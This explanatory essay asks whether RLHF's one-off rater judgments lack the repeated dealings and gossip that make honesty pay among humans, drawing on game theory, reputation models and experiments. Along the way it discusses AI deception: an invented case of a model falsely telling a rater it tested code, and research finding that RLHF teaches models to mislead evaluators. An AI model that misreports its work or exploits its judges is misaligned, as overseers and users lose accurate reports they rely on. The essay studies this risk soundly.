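# Whether episodic reward in AI training lacks the repeated interaction behind human sincerity

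## The argument from human reputation to sincere AI, and the objection to it

Sincerity is a stable disposition to say what one believes and to mean what one promises, without calculating each time whether a lie would be discovered. Some evolutionary psychologists explain such traits by reputation. People live among others who remember, gossip and choose whom to deal with, so being trustworthy may be the surest way to seem trustworthy. Writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether training could produce something similar in a language model, since trainers reward behavior that looks trustworthy. The objection is that training lacks the repeated interaction that the human explanation depends on.

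Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a villager owes his neighbour forty coins and swears he has already paid. The neighbour knows he is lying and will remember it. She tells her sister, who tells the miller, and next spring nobody will lend the villager seed. In the second, a language model writes a piece of code and tells a rater (a person who scores or compares model outputs for training) that it tested the code, though it ran no test. The rater has no time to check and gives a high score. The next day, a different rater who knows nothing about this answer scores the model's next one. If the first rater had spotted the lie, the penalty would have been one low score.

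### What sincerity is, and what it is not

Honest behaviour means not deceiving on a given occasion, whatever the motive. A shopkeeper who hands over the right change because the customer is counting it behaves honestly, but he is sincere only if he would do the same for a customer who cannot count. Sincerity requires honesty across a range of situations, including those where a lie would be safe, so one honest act is weak evidence of it.

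A sincere statement can still be inaccurate, as when a man directs a traveller to a bridge without knowing that last night's flood carried it away. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines an AI as truthful if what it says matches the world, and honest if what it says matches its own belief. The paper recommends truthfulness as the public standard, partly because applying it doesn't require deciding what it means for an AI to believe something. It also defines a lie without mentioning belief, as a false statement that is strategically selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no selection for truth. On that definition, the claim about the untested code is a lie if training favoured such claims because they score well.

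Kindness can conflict with sincerity, as when a friend praises a dull wedding speech without meaning it. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, note that people who lie in their relationships often do so for the other person's sake, for instance to spare their feelings. Training a model to be considerate may therefore not make it more sincere.

Skilled pretence is the hardest case to tell from sincerity. Suppose a swindler promptly repays small loans for ten years so that someone will trust him with a large one, which he means to keep. Until then he behaves like a sincere borrower, and the two differ only in what each would do once the sum is large enough.

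The literature uses "honesty" and "sincerity" loosely. In *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance*, Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar (2016) note that people often treat honesty, truthfulness and sincerity as the same thing, but they use "honesty" for a wider disposition to follow the moral rules of one's community, which includes being generous and not stealing. In the AI training literature, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) uses "honesty" to cover both giving accurate information and faithfully reporting the model's own internal state. Most of the evolutionary evidence concerns cooperation in general, such as sharing meat or paying into a common pot. It bears on sincerity only because people who want a good partner want, among other things, one who does not lie to them.

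### The evolutionary argument in five premises

Put as a chain, the argument is this:

1. People deal repeatedly with others who remember how they behaved.
2. News of their conduct spreads to people who were not there.
3. Others choose partners by that news, and exclusion costs more than most lies gain.
4. A lifelong pretence of trustworthiness is costly to keep up, or it leaks.
5. Selection therefore built motives for trustworthy conduct that work even when nobody is watching.

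Premises 1 and 2 come from the theory of reciprocity. According to *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025), in evolutionary models "I'll help you if you help me" can work when the same individuals meet repeatedly. Helping those who help others can work even between people who meet once, if observers witness the meeting and track reputations. A reputation here is a record of an individual's past conduct that changes how others later treat them. In the simplest model, by Nowak and Sigmund, the record is an "image score", the number of times a player has helped someone. As the review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* explains, players who consult the score can refuse a free-rider before losing anything to him, and Wedekind and Milinski found that people in the laboratory act on such scores.

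So gossip can substitute for repeated interaction. A villager who will never meet the miller again still has reason to deal fairly with him if the miller will tell others how he was treated. With either repetition or gossip, the villager is restrained by his continuation value, which is what his future dealings are worth to him now and so what he can lose by lying. Game theorists have worked out when that loss outweighs the gain from the lie. The same review says the benefit of a good reputation depends on factors including the size of the population, how reliably the scores spread and how many interactions remain.

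Premise 3 adds partner choice, the freedom to leave an untrustworthy partner and deal with someone else. Heintz and colleagues cite a study of Martu hunters in which people most often picked the generous hunters, not the most skilled, for cooperative hunts. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* reviews similar evidence from the laboratory, where people give more when an observer will later choose a partner than when partners are fixed or random. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* describes a "market for cooperators" in which good partners compete for one another and cheats end up with nobody. None of this work measures the other half of the premise, that a liar loses more from being excluded than he gains from the lie. That claim is plausible for someone who has to live in one village, but much less so for a pedlar who can start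 again in the next town.

Premise 4 needs an explanation of why a clever hypocrite does not do better than a sincere person. Heintz and colleagues call the hypocrite's approach the calculated Machiavellian strategy, which is to care only for material gain and behave well whenever the benefits to reputation will outweigh the sacrifice. The strategy fails when the hypocrite miscalculates, for example by cheating in the mistaken belief that nobody can see her, and loses her place in the group. They give less weight to the mental effort of calculating, since people are good at predicting one another anyway, and more to partners' interest in the motives behind deeds. Partners look for motives because a person who helped for selfish reasons is less likely to help next time.

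From there they reach premise 5. If the people choosing read motives accurately enough, the best way to appear to have good motives is to have them. Sperber and Baumard (2012), in *Moral reputation*, similarly suggest that obeying genuine moral motives may be the best way to secure a good reputation. But they add that reputation may be too important to depend on the moral sense alone, so they expect a robust concern for reputation to have evolved alongside it.

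Another argument for premise 5 does not need premise 4. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives it as the standard explanation of human honour. The rewards of a good reputation lie far in the future, and natural selection has difficulty finding genes that make people keep only the promises that will benefit them. An instinctive distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve. On this account, the sincere villager need not outperform a perfect hypocrite, because perfect hypocrites never evolved.

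Either route leads to less than perfect sincerity. Heintz and colleagues try to explain why people in experiments cheat when they have a clear incentive, but only by small margins. They propose that people judge their own conduct as they would judge a possible partner's, and want to pass that judgment. This motive works even when nobody is watching, but it allows any lie small enough for the liar to keep thinking well of himself.

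### Why a trait evolved and how it works

A child eats cake because she likes the taste, not to guard against famine. She probably likes sugar because ancestors who sought out ripe fruit ate better. Biologists separate these two kinds of explanation, and *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* applies the distinction to morals. The "why" question concerns the fitness consequences that explain why humans have morality, and the "how" question concerns the mental and social mechanisms that produce moral judgements. Heintz and colleagues call these two kinds of explanation "ultimate" and "proximate".

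If the evolutionary argument is right, reputation explains why there are people who pay their debts, but a villager need not think about his reputation when he pays. A cynic who says the villager is really just protecting his name confuses why such people exist with what motivates them.

Heintz and colleagues argue that real prosocial preferences and calculated Machiavellian strategy are two mechanisms with the same evolutionary function, managing reputation among possible partners. Humans appear to have both. Knowing that a process rewards a trustworthy reputation is therefore not enough to tell which of the two it will produce, and this is as true of AI training as of evolution.

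Repeated dealings also shape people on two timescales. Over generations, they influence which genes persist. Within a single life, people learn from them, as a boy does when he lies to his friends and loses them. Training adjusts a model directly in response to what it has just done, so it is arguably closer to this kind of learning than to evolution.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing, where an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the parameters to make the word or fragment that actually comes next more probable. After enough training, the model can continue almost any text. Continuing text is not the same as answering a question,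 so developers then train the model to imitate examples of good answers, many of them written by people.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters see two or more answers to the same request and pick the better one. Training requires more answers than raters can read, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes this network as a model of human preferences. It then acts as the reward function. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Researchers call the language model in this role a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability in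 each situation.

An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which training adds up reward. It may be one answer, or a long task in which the model searches files, writes code and runs it. Credit assignment determines which actions in the episode a reward strengthens or weakens.

Developers can repeat the loop many times. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated both the preference model and the policy about once a week with fresh human feedback. For mathematics and programming, developers often also use an automatic checker that compares the result with a known answer or runs a set of tests. Raters, reward models and checkers are all judges of conduct, like the villager's neighbour. But *RLHF Deciphered* notes that feedback in RLHF typically concerns the model's outputs. The rater marks the answer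 on the screen, much as an examiner marks an anonymous script.

### From neighbours to raters

In the AI version of the argument, raters and reward models judge the policy during training, as neighbours judge a person. If they keep rewarding trustworthy conduct and are good enough at detecting imitations of it, the policy that scores best may be one that is trustworthy, and training may settle on that policy.

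The fullest statement of this idea is in *niceness is unnatural*, by Nate Soares, who rejects it. He describes a view on which a young AI mind grows up among other agents, receives positive reinforcement for playing nicely with them and negative reinforcement for crossing them, and so takes kindness into its core goals. The evidence he gives for the view is that humans can detect cheaters and people who want a deal without caring about the other party, and that such people do worse. Soares presents the view as an amalgam of what he tentatively understands Divia Eden, John Wentworth and the advocates of shard theory, a research programme on how reinforcement forms values, to be suggesting. He rejects it chiefly because a mind can achieve what kindness achieves in other ways. The view concerns kindness and compassion, so a version about sincerity is narrower and requires less of the model,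 though, as the wedding speech illustrates, making a model kind would not guarantee that it was sincere.

The extension to AI depends on how well the judges can detect insincerity. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that RLHF as developers practise it rewards perceived sincerity over accuracy, and so produces a model that is indifferent to the truth and speaks as if it knows when it does not. The argument is philosophical rather than experimental, but it identifies the right difficulty, because a rater who cannot distinguish a sincere answer from a convincing one gives both the same score.

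The objection from episodic reward begins earlier in the argument, with premises 1 to 3. The rater who scores today's answer did not see yesterday's, and the reward model keeps no record of who answered, so nobody in the neighbour's position remembers earlier answers. No rater can warn the next one or refuse to deal with the model again. If the rater or reward model misses a false claim, nothing in a later episode penalizes the model for it.

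Different writers have argued the two halves of this. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* traces human honour to repeated deals and the value of a reputation for keeping them, and doubts that gradient descent will find the same shortcut that evolution did. A forum post, *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, comes close to making the comparison. It argues that people keep to their group's norms because of a loss that arises "where survival meets social ties"; a model in reinforcement learning can lose reward, but that is a different kind of loss. Evans and colleagues make the related point that not all the usual legal and customary ways of holding a speaker to account carry over to AI.

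The episodic half of the objection comes from Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*. He defines an episode, roughly, as the span of time beyond which training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about consequences. He does not apply this definition to sincerity or reputation. He also warns that what developers call an episode may not be the unit that training enforces, and that a model can come to care about a longer span even without pressure to do so. The full objection is a composite of these writers' arguments. None of them has defended it as a whole, and no other published author is known to have joined the two halves.

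Gossip can replace repeated interaction, so the composite argument has to show that AI training lacks both. Showing that each rater meets the model only once is not enough. A villager who visits the miller only once still has reason not to cheat him, because the miller can tell others. The argument must also show that no record of the model's conduct passes from one rater to another.

Even then, the absence of a record may matter less than the quality of the judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared ordinary RLHF with training on an oracle reward, which scores answers by whether they are correct. Under the ordinary reward, human approval and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers both rose much more. The paper concludes that the model learned from the ordinary reward to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when it was wrong, while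 the oracle reward led to fewer such side effects. The two rewards differed in what they could detect, not in memory. The result concerns misleading answers to questions and programming problems, and a model that misleads less often is not necessarily sincere. But it does show that better judgement within an episode can remove some of the reward for deceit, even without a record of past behaviour.

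In a village, though, memory and good judgement are hard to separate. The neighbour is difficult to fool partly because she has watched the villager for twenty years and can compare what he says today with what he said before. A rater who sees only one answer has no such record. Episodic judgement may therefore undermine premise 4 as well as the first three, since a pretence that others would notice over decades has to last only a few minutes.

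## How repeated dealings and gossip make honesty pay

When the villager denies his debt, he keeps forty coins but risks losing a neighbour who would have lent to him and traded with him for years. Premises 1 to 3 imply that, for most human ancestors, most lies risked a loss larger than the gain. Whether that is true depends on how long dealings last, how often lies are discovered and how far the news spreads.

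### When a lie costs more than it gains

Let a lie gain the liar an amount g. Each later dealing with the same partner is worth v to him, and after every dealing another follows with probability d. The partner discovers the lie with probability p, and if she does, she ends the relationship. The next dealing would have happened with probability d, the one after it with probability d², and so on, so the liar's continuation value is

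v(d + d² + d³ + …) = dv/(1 − d).

He loses this with probability p. Honesty therefore pays when

g ≤ p·d·v/(1 − d).

Suppose a lie gains 3, each later dealing is worth 1, and the partner discovers half of all lies. If d is 0.9, the later dealings are worth 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the expected loss from lying is 4.5, so honesty pays. If d is 0.5, the later dealings are worth only 1 and the expected loss is 0.5, so lying pays. Even certain discovery would not deter this lie, because the liar would lose only 1. At d = 0 there are no later dealings to lose, so nothing deters the liar. With these numbers, honesty pays when d is above about 0.86.

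Lying habitually does no better than lying once. A lie that the partner doesn't discover leaves the relationship unchanged, so the liar faces the same comparison at the next dealing, with the same result.

The value v counts only how much more a dealing is worth to the liar than the next-best option. For a pedlar who can start again in the next town, v is close to zero and almost any lie is profitable. Partner choice therefore helps liars as well as their victims. This problem is acute in online markets. Wolitzky (2022) explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that a trader who can rejoin under another name can never end up worse off than a newcomer. One remedy is to give newcomers poor terms at first, so that a cheat who starts again loses something.

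The inequality includes only what a liar loses later. If the partner can also fine him on the spot, the right-hand side gains another term, p times the fine, which remains even when d = 0. For example, an examiner who catches a candidate copying can fail him even if the two will never meet again. Repeated dealings are therefore one way to deter lying, but a judge who detects enough lies and punishes them immediately can deter it without them.

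### Repetition in the laboratory

Economists test the effect of repetition with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The same two people play repeatedly, and a random draw after each round decides whether they continue, so the experimenter can set d. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 1, mutual defection earns 0, and defecting against a cooperator earns 1 + g. Self-interested players can then sustain cooperation only if d is at least g/(1 + g). This is the inequality for honesty with v = 1, and with p = 1 because each player sees what the other did.

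*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. In most of these experiments, each person played many repeated games in one sitting, with a new partner for each. The table gives the paper's estimates of the percentage of players who cooperate in the first round of a game in which defecting against a cooperator gains 0.5 and cooperating with a defector loses 0.5.

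| Probability of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.895 | 62 | 69 | 81 |

Beginners barely respond to the odds of meeting again, but after fifteen games their behavior differs by about 61 percentage points between short and long relationships. People can evidently learn the value of a continuing relationship in an afternoon, so this part of premise 1 doesn't depend on selection over generations.

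Many players defect even when the inequality is satisfied. In the fifteenth game, 53 percent of players cooperated where self-interest could sustain cooperation, against 17 percent where it could not. Part of the reason is that players fear the other will defect. Someone who cooperates with a defector loses an amount l, which does not appear in the inequality, and people cooperate less when l is large. Dal Bó and Fréchette predict cooperation better with a stricter threshold, (g + l)/(1 + g + l). Above it, cooperating has the higher expected payoff even for a player who thinks the partner is as likely to defect throughout as to cooperate until someone defects. Similarly, a villager who expects his neighbour to cheat him next week has little reason to be honest with her today.

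Cooperation also typically collapses towards the end of a game when the players know which round is the last. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games of fixed length with games that ended at random, and found more cooperation in the random ones even when both had the same expected length.

These experiments, like most of the evidence on reputation, measure cooperation rather than truth-telling. The experiment in the review that comes closest to measuring honesty is a trust game by Engle-Warnick and Slonim, in which one player has to rely on another. By the last ten of fifty games, players were more trusting and more trustworthy when the ending was random.

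### What gossip adds to the loss

At d = 0.5, when the neighbour discovers half of all lies, the villager gained by lying. Suppose he also has ten other partners, each worth as much to him as the neighbour, and each has a 0.6 probability of hearing about a discovered lie and dropping him. On average six hear of it, so he loses seven relationships worth 1 each, including the neighbour's. His expected loss from lying is then 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, so he is again better off being honest.

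If the neighbour is about to leave the village for good, only the other ten partners matter, and the expected loss is 3, equal to the gain from the lie. Two more partners who might hear about the lie would raise the expected loss to 3.6.

Biologists call it direct reciprocity when the person helped or harmed returns the treatment, and indirect reciprocity when others do. The image score comes from the standard model of indirect reciprocity, in Nowak and Sigmund's *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (1998). In each round the computer picks one player who can help and another who would receive the help. A player's score starts at 0, rises by one when he helps, and falls by one when he refuses. Each player has a fixed minimum and refuses to help anybody whose score is below it. Players who earn more leave more offspring.

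In one run with 100 players, helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. After 150 generations, nearly the whole population helped anyone with a score of 0 or more and refused everyone else. Each player had about 2.5 interactions in a lifetime and almost never met the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity cannot explain the result.

A simpler version yields an exact condition. A player has a good reputation if he helped the last time he could, and a bad one if he refused. Helping costs c and benefits the recipient by b. A potential helper knows the recipient's reputation with probability q, and gives him the benefit of the doubt otherwise. Cooperation can then hold out against defectors only if

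q > c/b.

A player who refuses to help saves c but has a bad name until his next turn to help. In a long game he is as likely to receive as to give in any round, so on average he is a recipient once before that turn. If the other player knows about the refusal, which has probability q, the refuser loses b. His expected loss is qb, which deters him only if it exceeds c. People therefore need to know just over one reputation in ten when the benefit b is ten times c, and more than half when b is twice c.

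For a bad reputation to matter, players must also play more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds on average. That threshold is only about 1.2 when helpers give up a tenth of what recipients gain and everyone knows every reputation, but it rises to 5 if players know only 15 percent of reputations.

A high q is harder to maintain in larger groups. Nowak and Sigmund ran simulations in which about ten randomly chosen players observed each interaction, however large the population. Cooperative strategies made up 90 percent of the total in groups of 20, 47 percent in groups of 50 and 18 percent in groups of 100. Premise 2 is therefore much more likely to hold in a camp or a hamlet than in a city, unless the city has some way of recording conduct.

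People also have to use the record when deciding how to treat others. When the simulated players considered only their own scores and ignored those of others, fewer than 0.1 percent of interactions were cooperative, because a good score did not earn a player better treatment.

### Why judges need the reason for a refusal

A plain image score penalises people who punish cheats, because it counts only help given and help refused. If the neighbour refuses next spring to lend seed to the man who cheated her, she looks ungenerous and her own score falls. It is therefore safer to help everybody.

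The simulations cycled endlessly. Players who refused to help low scorers drove out defectors. With defectors gone, players who helped everyone did as well as the stricter players and spread by chance. They were easy to exploit, so defectors returned until stricter players drove them out again. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) credit Leimar and Hammerstein, and Panchanathan and Boyd, with showing in the early 2000s that image scoring is evolutionarily unstable.

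The remedy is to judge an act in its context. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts social norms by how much the judge takes into account. Under a first-order norm, such as image scoring, the judge considers only what the person did. Under a second-order norm, the judge also considers the recipient's reputation, and so can tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. A third-order norm adds the person's own previous reputation.

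If people are judged either good or bad, a third-order norm covers eight cases: a good or bad person helps or refuses a good or bad recipient. Each case can be judged good or bad, so there are 256 possible norms. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched them in the mid-2000s and found eight that robustly support cooperation, now known as the "leading eight". All eight give the same judgment in five cases. Anyone who helps a good person is judged good, anyone who refuses a good person is judged bad, and a good person who refuses a bad one is still judged good. Either judgment is possible in each of the other three cases, which gives the eight norms.

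The best-known rules in the set differ on how to judge someone who helps a cheat. Under Simple Standing the helper keeps a good reputation, while under Stern Judging he gets a bad one. Either rule protects the neighbour's reputation when she refuses the seed, provided the village knows why she refused. Premise 2 therefore requires that news about what someone did also include enough about the other party for listeners to interpret it.

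### Mistaken and private judgements

The leading eight work well when everyone shares the same opinion of each person. Suppose the miller never heard about the forty coins and still thinks the villager is honest. When the neighbour refuses the villager seed, the miller sees her turn away a good man and concludes that she is bad. If he then refuses to deal with her, her sister thinks badly of him. A single disagreement can spread this way through a whole village, even if everyone follows the same norm. In simulations that Hilbe and colleagues published in 2018, the leading eight sustained much less cooperation when players formed their own opinions from incomplete and sometimes mistaken observations.

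Mistakes also weaken the incentive to be honest within a single pair. In the earlier case with d = 0.9, lying carried an expected loss of 4.5. If the neighbour takes one honest statement in ten for a lie and ends the relationship, an honest villager's future with her is worth about 4.7 instead of 9, because a mistake will eventually end it. Lying raises the chance of a break only from 0.1 to 0.5, so the extra loss from lying is 0.4 × 4.7, or about 1.9, which is less than the 3 that the lie gains. If she mistook honest statements for lies as often as she caught real lies, lying would not raise the chance of a break at all, and the prospect of future dealings would not deter him, however long they might last.

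This arithmetic assumes a neighbour who never forgives. Real people can forgive, and laboratory results are more encouraging. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a series of games in which the computer usually had a one-in-eight chance of reversing a player's choice. Players still cooperated about as much as one would expect without errors, or more. But in another experiment, by Aoyagi and Fréchette, cooperation fell as the players' information about each other became noisier.

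In groups, the damage can be permanent. Wei and colleagues extended the theory from pairs to public goods games, in which several people contribute to a common pot. Under the best norms, a person in good standing contributes if all the others are in good standing and stops if exactly one of them is not. Of these 128 norms, 12 have a tipping point. If mistakes or a spell of cheating leave too few people in good standing, the rest can find hardly anyone with whom to restore their own, and the group settles into a state where almost everyone is in bad standing and nobody contributes. The pairwise models eventually recover from such a state.

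### Cooperation among strangers

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even when people know nothing about the partner they are facing. His players change partners continually, and in the extreme case each knows only their own experience.

*Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) describes a game in which all the players are randomly paired in every period for one round of the prisoner's dilemma. They cannot recognise past partners or see what happens in other pairs. Each player cooperates until he meets a defection, then defects against everyone forever. If one player cheats, his victim cheats the next person, who cheats another, and the defections spread until they reach the original cheater. Cheating therefore brings him a one-time gain but loses him the benefit of a cooperative community, so if he is patient enough, he does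 better to cooperate.

The victim of a defection has to be willing to defect in turn, which is hard to arrange. After a single defection she knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating, and by continuing to cooperate she can slow the spread of defection and keep benefiting from their cooperation. She will defect only if the loss from cooperating with a defector, l, is large enough, so Kandori's theorem requires a large l as well as patient players. The required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows. The arrangement is also fragile, since one accidental defection eventually destroys cooperation everywhere.

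Glenn Ellison fixed much of this in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). In one version, all players see the same random number each period, and if it is high enough, they forget the past and start cooperating again. This amnesty limits how much a victim can gain by not punishing, so she is willing to punish. Sufficiently patient players can then sustain cooperation whatever the sizes of g and l, and a small rate of accidents no longer destroys it. Ellison also showed that players can sustain cooperation without the shared random number.

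Lying to a buyer is a somewhat different problem. Pei gives the example of sellers who choose between good and shoddy work and buyers who choose whether to trust them. A cheated buyer gains nothing by distrusting the next seller if that seller is probably honest, so she has no reason to pass the punishment on. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, avoid this problem with an initial phase in which one side builds trust by resisting the temptation to cheat. Buyers wait to punish cheating in that phase until they can expect many others to be punishing too. The result requires a large community and very patient players.

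These proofs show that a cheat can be punished even if he never meets the same judge again, nobody gossips, and nobody knows who he is. But he has to stay in the community long enough for the consequences to reach him. The raters who score a language model are also strangers, but Kandori's strangers punish by changing how they treat the next person they meet.

The theorems may apply only partly to real communities. In *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) added a few players who never cooperate. Cooperation then becomes impossible in large groups of anonymous players, given a technical assumption about how the number of uncooperative players varies. Letting players recognise one another helps little unless their patience grows at least as fast as the square root of the group's size. Wolitzky concludes that realistic community enforcement needs sanctions aimed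 at particular people, supported by a great deal of information and communication.

Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, tested the possibility Kandori raised. They ran 28 sessions with 344 students, mostly in groups of 14 and sometimes of 6. Mutual cooperation paid each player 20 cents, mutual defection paid 10, and a player who defected against a cooperator got 30 while the cooperator got nothing. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9. In some sessions players kept the same partner for a whole game, and in others they changed partners after every round. With these payoffs, self-interested players could in theory have cooperated fully under either arrangement.

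Cooperation began at similar levels in both kinds of session. With fixed partners, it rose as the players gained experience. With changing partners, it fell towards zero, even though, in the sessions where the experimenters asked, at least half the players said they would cooperate if enough others did. Telling players what their new partner had done in the previous round made little difference.

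That last result counts somewhat against premise 2, though one anonymous fact about the latest round is a poor substitute for gossip. Experiments that disclosed more of a player's history had mixed results. Duffy and Ochs mention one by Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis in which disclosure strongly affected cooperation at the start, but cooperation still declined as players gained experience. In another, by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, people gave much more when later partners would see their image score, at least where giving was expensive.

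Kandori's second result shows that labels can replace gossip. If each person carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community revises it systematically, any mutually beneficial outcome becomes possible among people who keep changing partners.

### Gossip observed

In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (2007), Sommerfeld and colleagues had students play a helping game and write short comments about how others had behaved. Later players read these comments before deciding whether to help the person described, and they helped more when the comments were positive. The comments swayed them even when they could also see a record of the person's actual decisions, which should have made the gossip redundant. So gossip does carry reputations, as premise 2 requires, but it can also distort them, and a liar whose friends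 praise him may get more help than his record warrants.

Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, added exclusion. Their 216 participants played a public goods game in small groups that changed after each round. In one version, players could send a note about a former group member to that person's next group. In another, the next group could also vote to exclude someone from a round. People readily passed on what they knew, and recipients used it to exclude those who had been selfish, which made it safer for everyone else to contribute. Once excluded players returned, they contributed about as much as the others. That fits premise 3, although excluded players lost only one round's earnings, not their livelihoods.

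Fieldwork covers people who have to live with one another. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner studied the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana and Namibia, who lived largely by hunting and gathering when she began. In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005) she analysed 308 conversations. Criticism was far more common than praise and ranged from jokes and mime through mild complaint to harsh rebuke. Violence was rare. People often criticised an offender together, so no one person bore the consequences of a quarrel alone. In *Embers of Society* (2014) she reported that about a third of daytime talk was complaint, criticism and gossip, while talk by the fire at night was mostly stories.

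These findings support the first two premises well, since people in small communities did watch and discuss one another constantly. They support premise 3 less directly. Most offenders were scolded and stayed in the group, so the usual punishment for misconduct was much milder than exclusion. The threat of exclusion may still have deterred people, but conversations recorded over a few seasons are not enough to establish how much exclusion harmed those who suffered it, or how that harm compared with what they had gained.

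Evidence from modern communities also supports this. Wolitzky describes a study by Miguel and Gugerty, which found that ethnically diverse areas of rural western Kenya had worse-funded schools and worse-maintained wells. School committees there were also less likely to press parents who had fallen behind with their fees. Miguel and Gugerty argue that people can apply sanctions within an ethnic group, where news and favours circulate, but not across groups. Similarly, in experiments in Kampala by Habyarimana and colleagues, players were more generous to members of their own ethnic group only when the recipient could see who was giving. When they were anonymous, players treated everyone alike, which suggests that they feared later consequences more than they favoured their own people.

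In online markets such as eBay, strangers often deal only once, but ratings tell later customers how earlier ones fared. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels found strong signs of retaliation in eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. Sellers often rated buyers just after buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative, so a cheated buyer had reason to keep quiet. In 2008 eBay changed the system so that only sellers receive ratings, which made it safer for buyers to report a cheat. Villagers get similar protection when they criticise an offender together.

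Gossip also makes it harder to learn that lying is punished. If a cheated partner retaliates in the next round, the liar can easily connect the punishment with the lie. When the punishment comes weeks later from a third person, the liar may not make that connection. Lin and colleagues found the same difficulty in artificial learners placed in a population that followed fixed reputation norms. Learners using standard reinforcement learning methods could not trace a reward back through other players' opinions to the act that had shaped them. Wherever the situation called for helping some players and refusing others, they ended up treating everyone alike. Learners that estimated the effect of each act using a learned model of the other players reached 99 percent of the payoff from full cooperation. So even where the inequality favours honesty, a learner that relies on trial and error may fail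 to discover this.

### Honest behaviour without sincere motives

The inequality does not include what the villager cares about. A calculating man, like the swindler with his small loans, tells the truth as long as p·d·v/(1 − d) is larger than g and stops when it is not, for instance on the day before he emigrates.

Laboratory evidence suggests that much of the cooperation in repeated games is calculated. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, players could make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last. Many cooperated if the game might continue and defected if it would not, and few returned a partner's cooperation in the final round. When Dreber and colleagues asked players for their reasons, most said they mainly wanted to earn the most points in the long run. Generosity in a separate giving game predicted who would cooperate only when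 repetition did not make cooperation profitable.

In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, some groups learned to cooperate with fixed partners, but their cooperation broke down at once when the experimenters switched them to changing partners. A settled disposition to cooperate would not have disappeared so quickly.

The experiments show that repetition can produce reliable cooperation among people who calculate each round whether cooperating still benefits them. Premises 1 to 3 could therefore all be true of a village in which nobody was sincere. But anonymous students playing for cents may well be more calculating than they are with friends, and the experiments provide little evidence about how lifelong dealings shaped human motives over thousands of generations.

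## Why reputation might favour real sincerity over good acting

The swindler stays honest only while honesty benefits him, so a lender who could read his motives would refuse him the large loan. Premises 4 and 5 therefore depend on how well people read motives and how hard motives are to fake.

In a 1971 passage quoted in *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015), the biologist Robert Trivers imagined someone who makes amends for a misdeed out of calculation rather than feeling. Trivers thought we should distrust such a person, because the same calculation may lead him to cheat later, when detection is unlikely or the person he cheats is unlikely to survive.

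### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank addressed this problem in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Suppose two villagers want to open a shop, and the one who will keep the books could steal from the till without leaving a trace. The chance of discovery in the inequality for honesty is then zero, so stealing benefits her more than honesty, however many future dealings they expect. Her partner can foresee that a calculating bookkeeper would steal, so they never open the shop.

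A bookkeeper who would feel too guilty to steal gives up the money she could take from the till, but she gains a share in the shop if her prospective partner can tell what sort of person she is. On Frank's account, emotions such as guilt and love commit people to conduct they would reject if they calculated their own interest when tempted. Others reward this commitment when they choose a partner, before any temptation arises, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone discovering a theft.

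The argument requires signs of emotion that a cheat cannot easily copy. Hoffman and colleagues cite evidence that some expressions of emotion are hard to fake and that people rely on them when deciding whether to cooperate. Frank and two colleagues found that strangers who had talked for about half an hour could predict each other's choices in a single prisoner's dilemma better than chance. But people also fail to detect a lot of deception. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied a television show in which contestants play for large sums after earlier rounds in which they can lie. Contestants cooperated less with liars, but only if the liars had told a certain type of lie.

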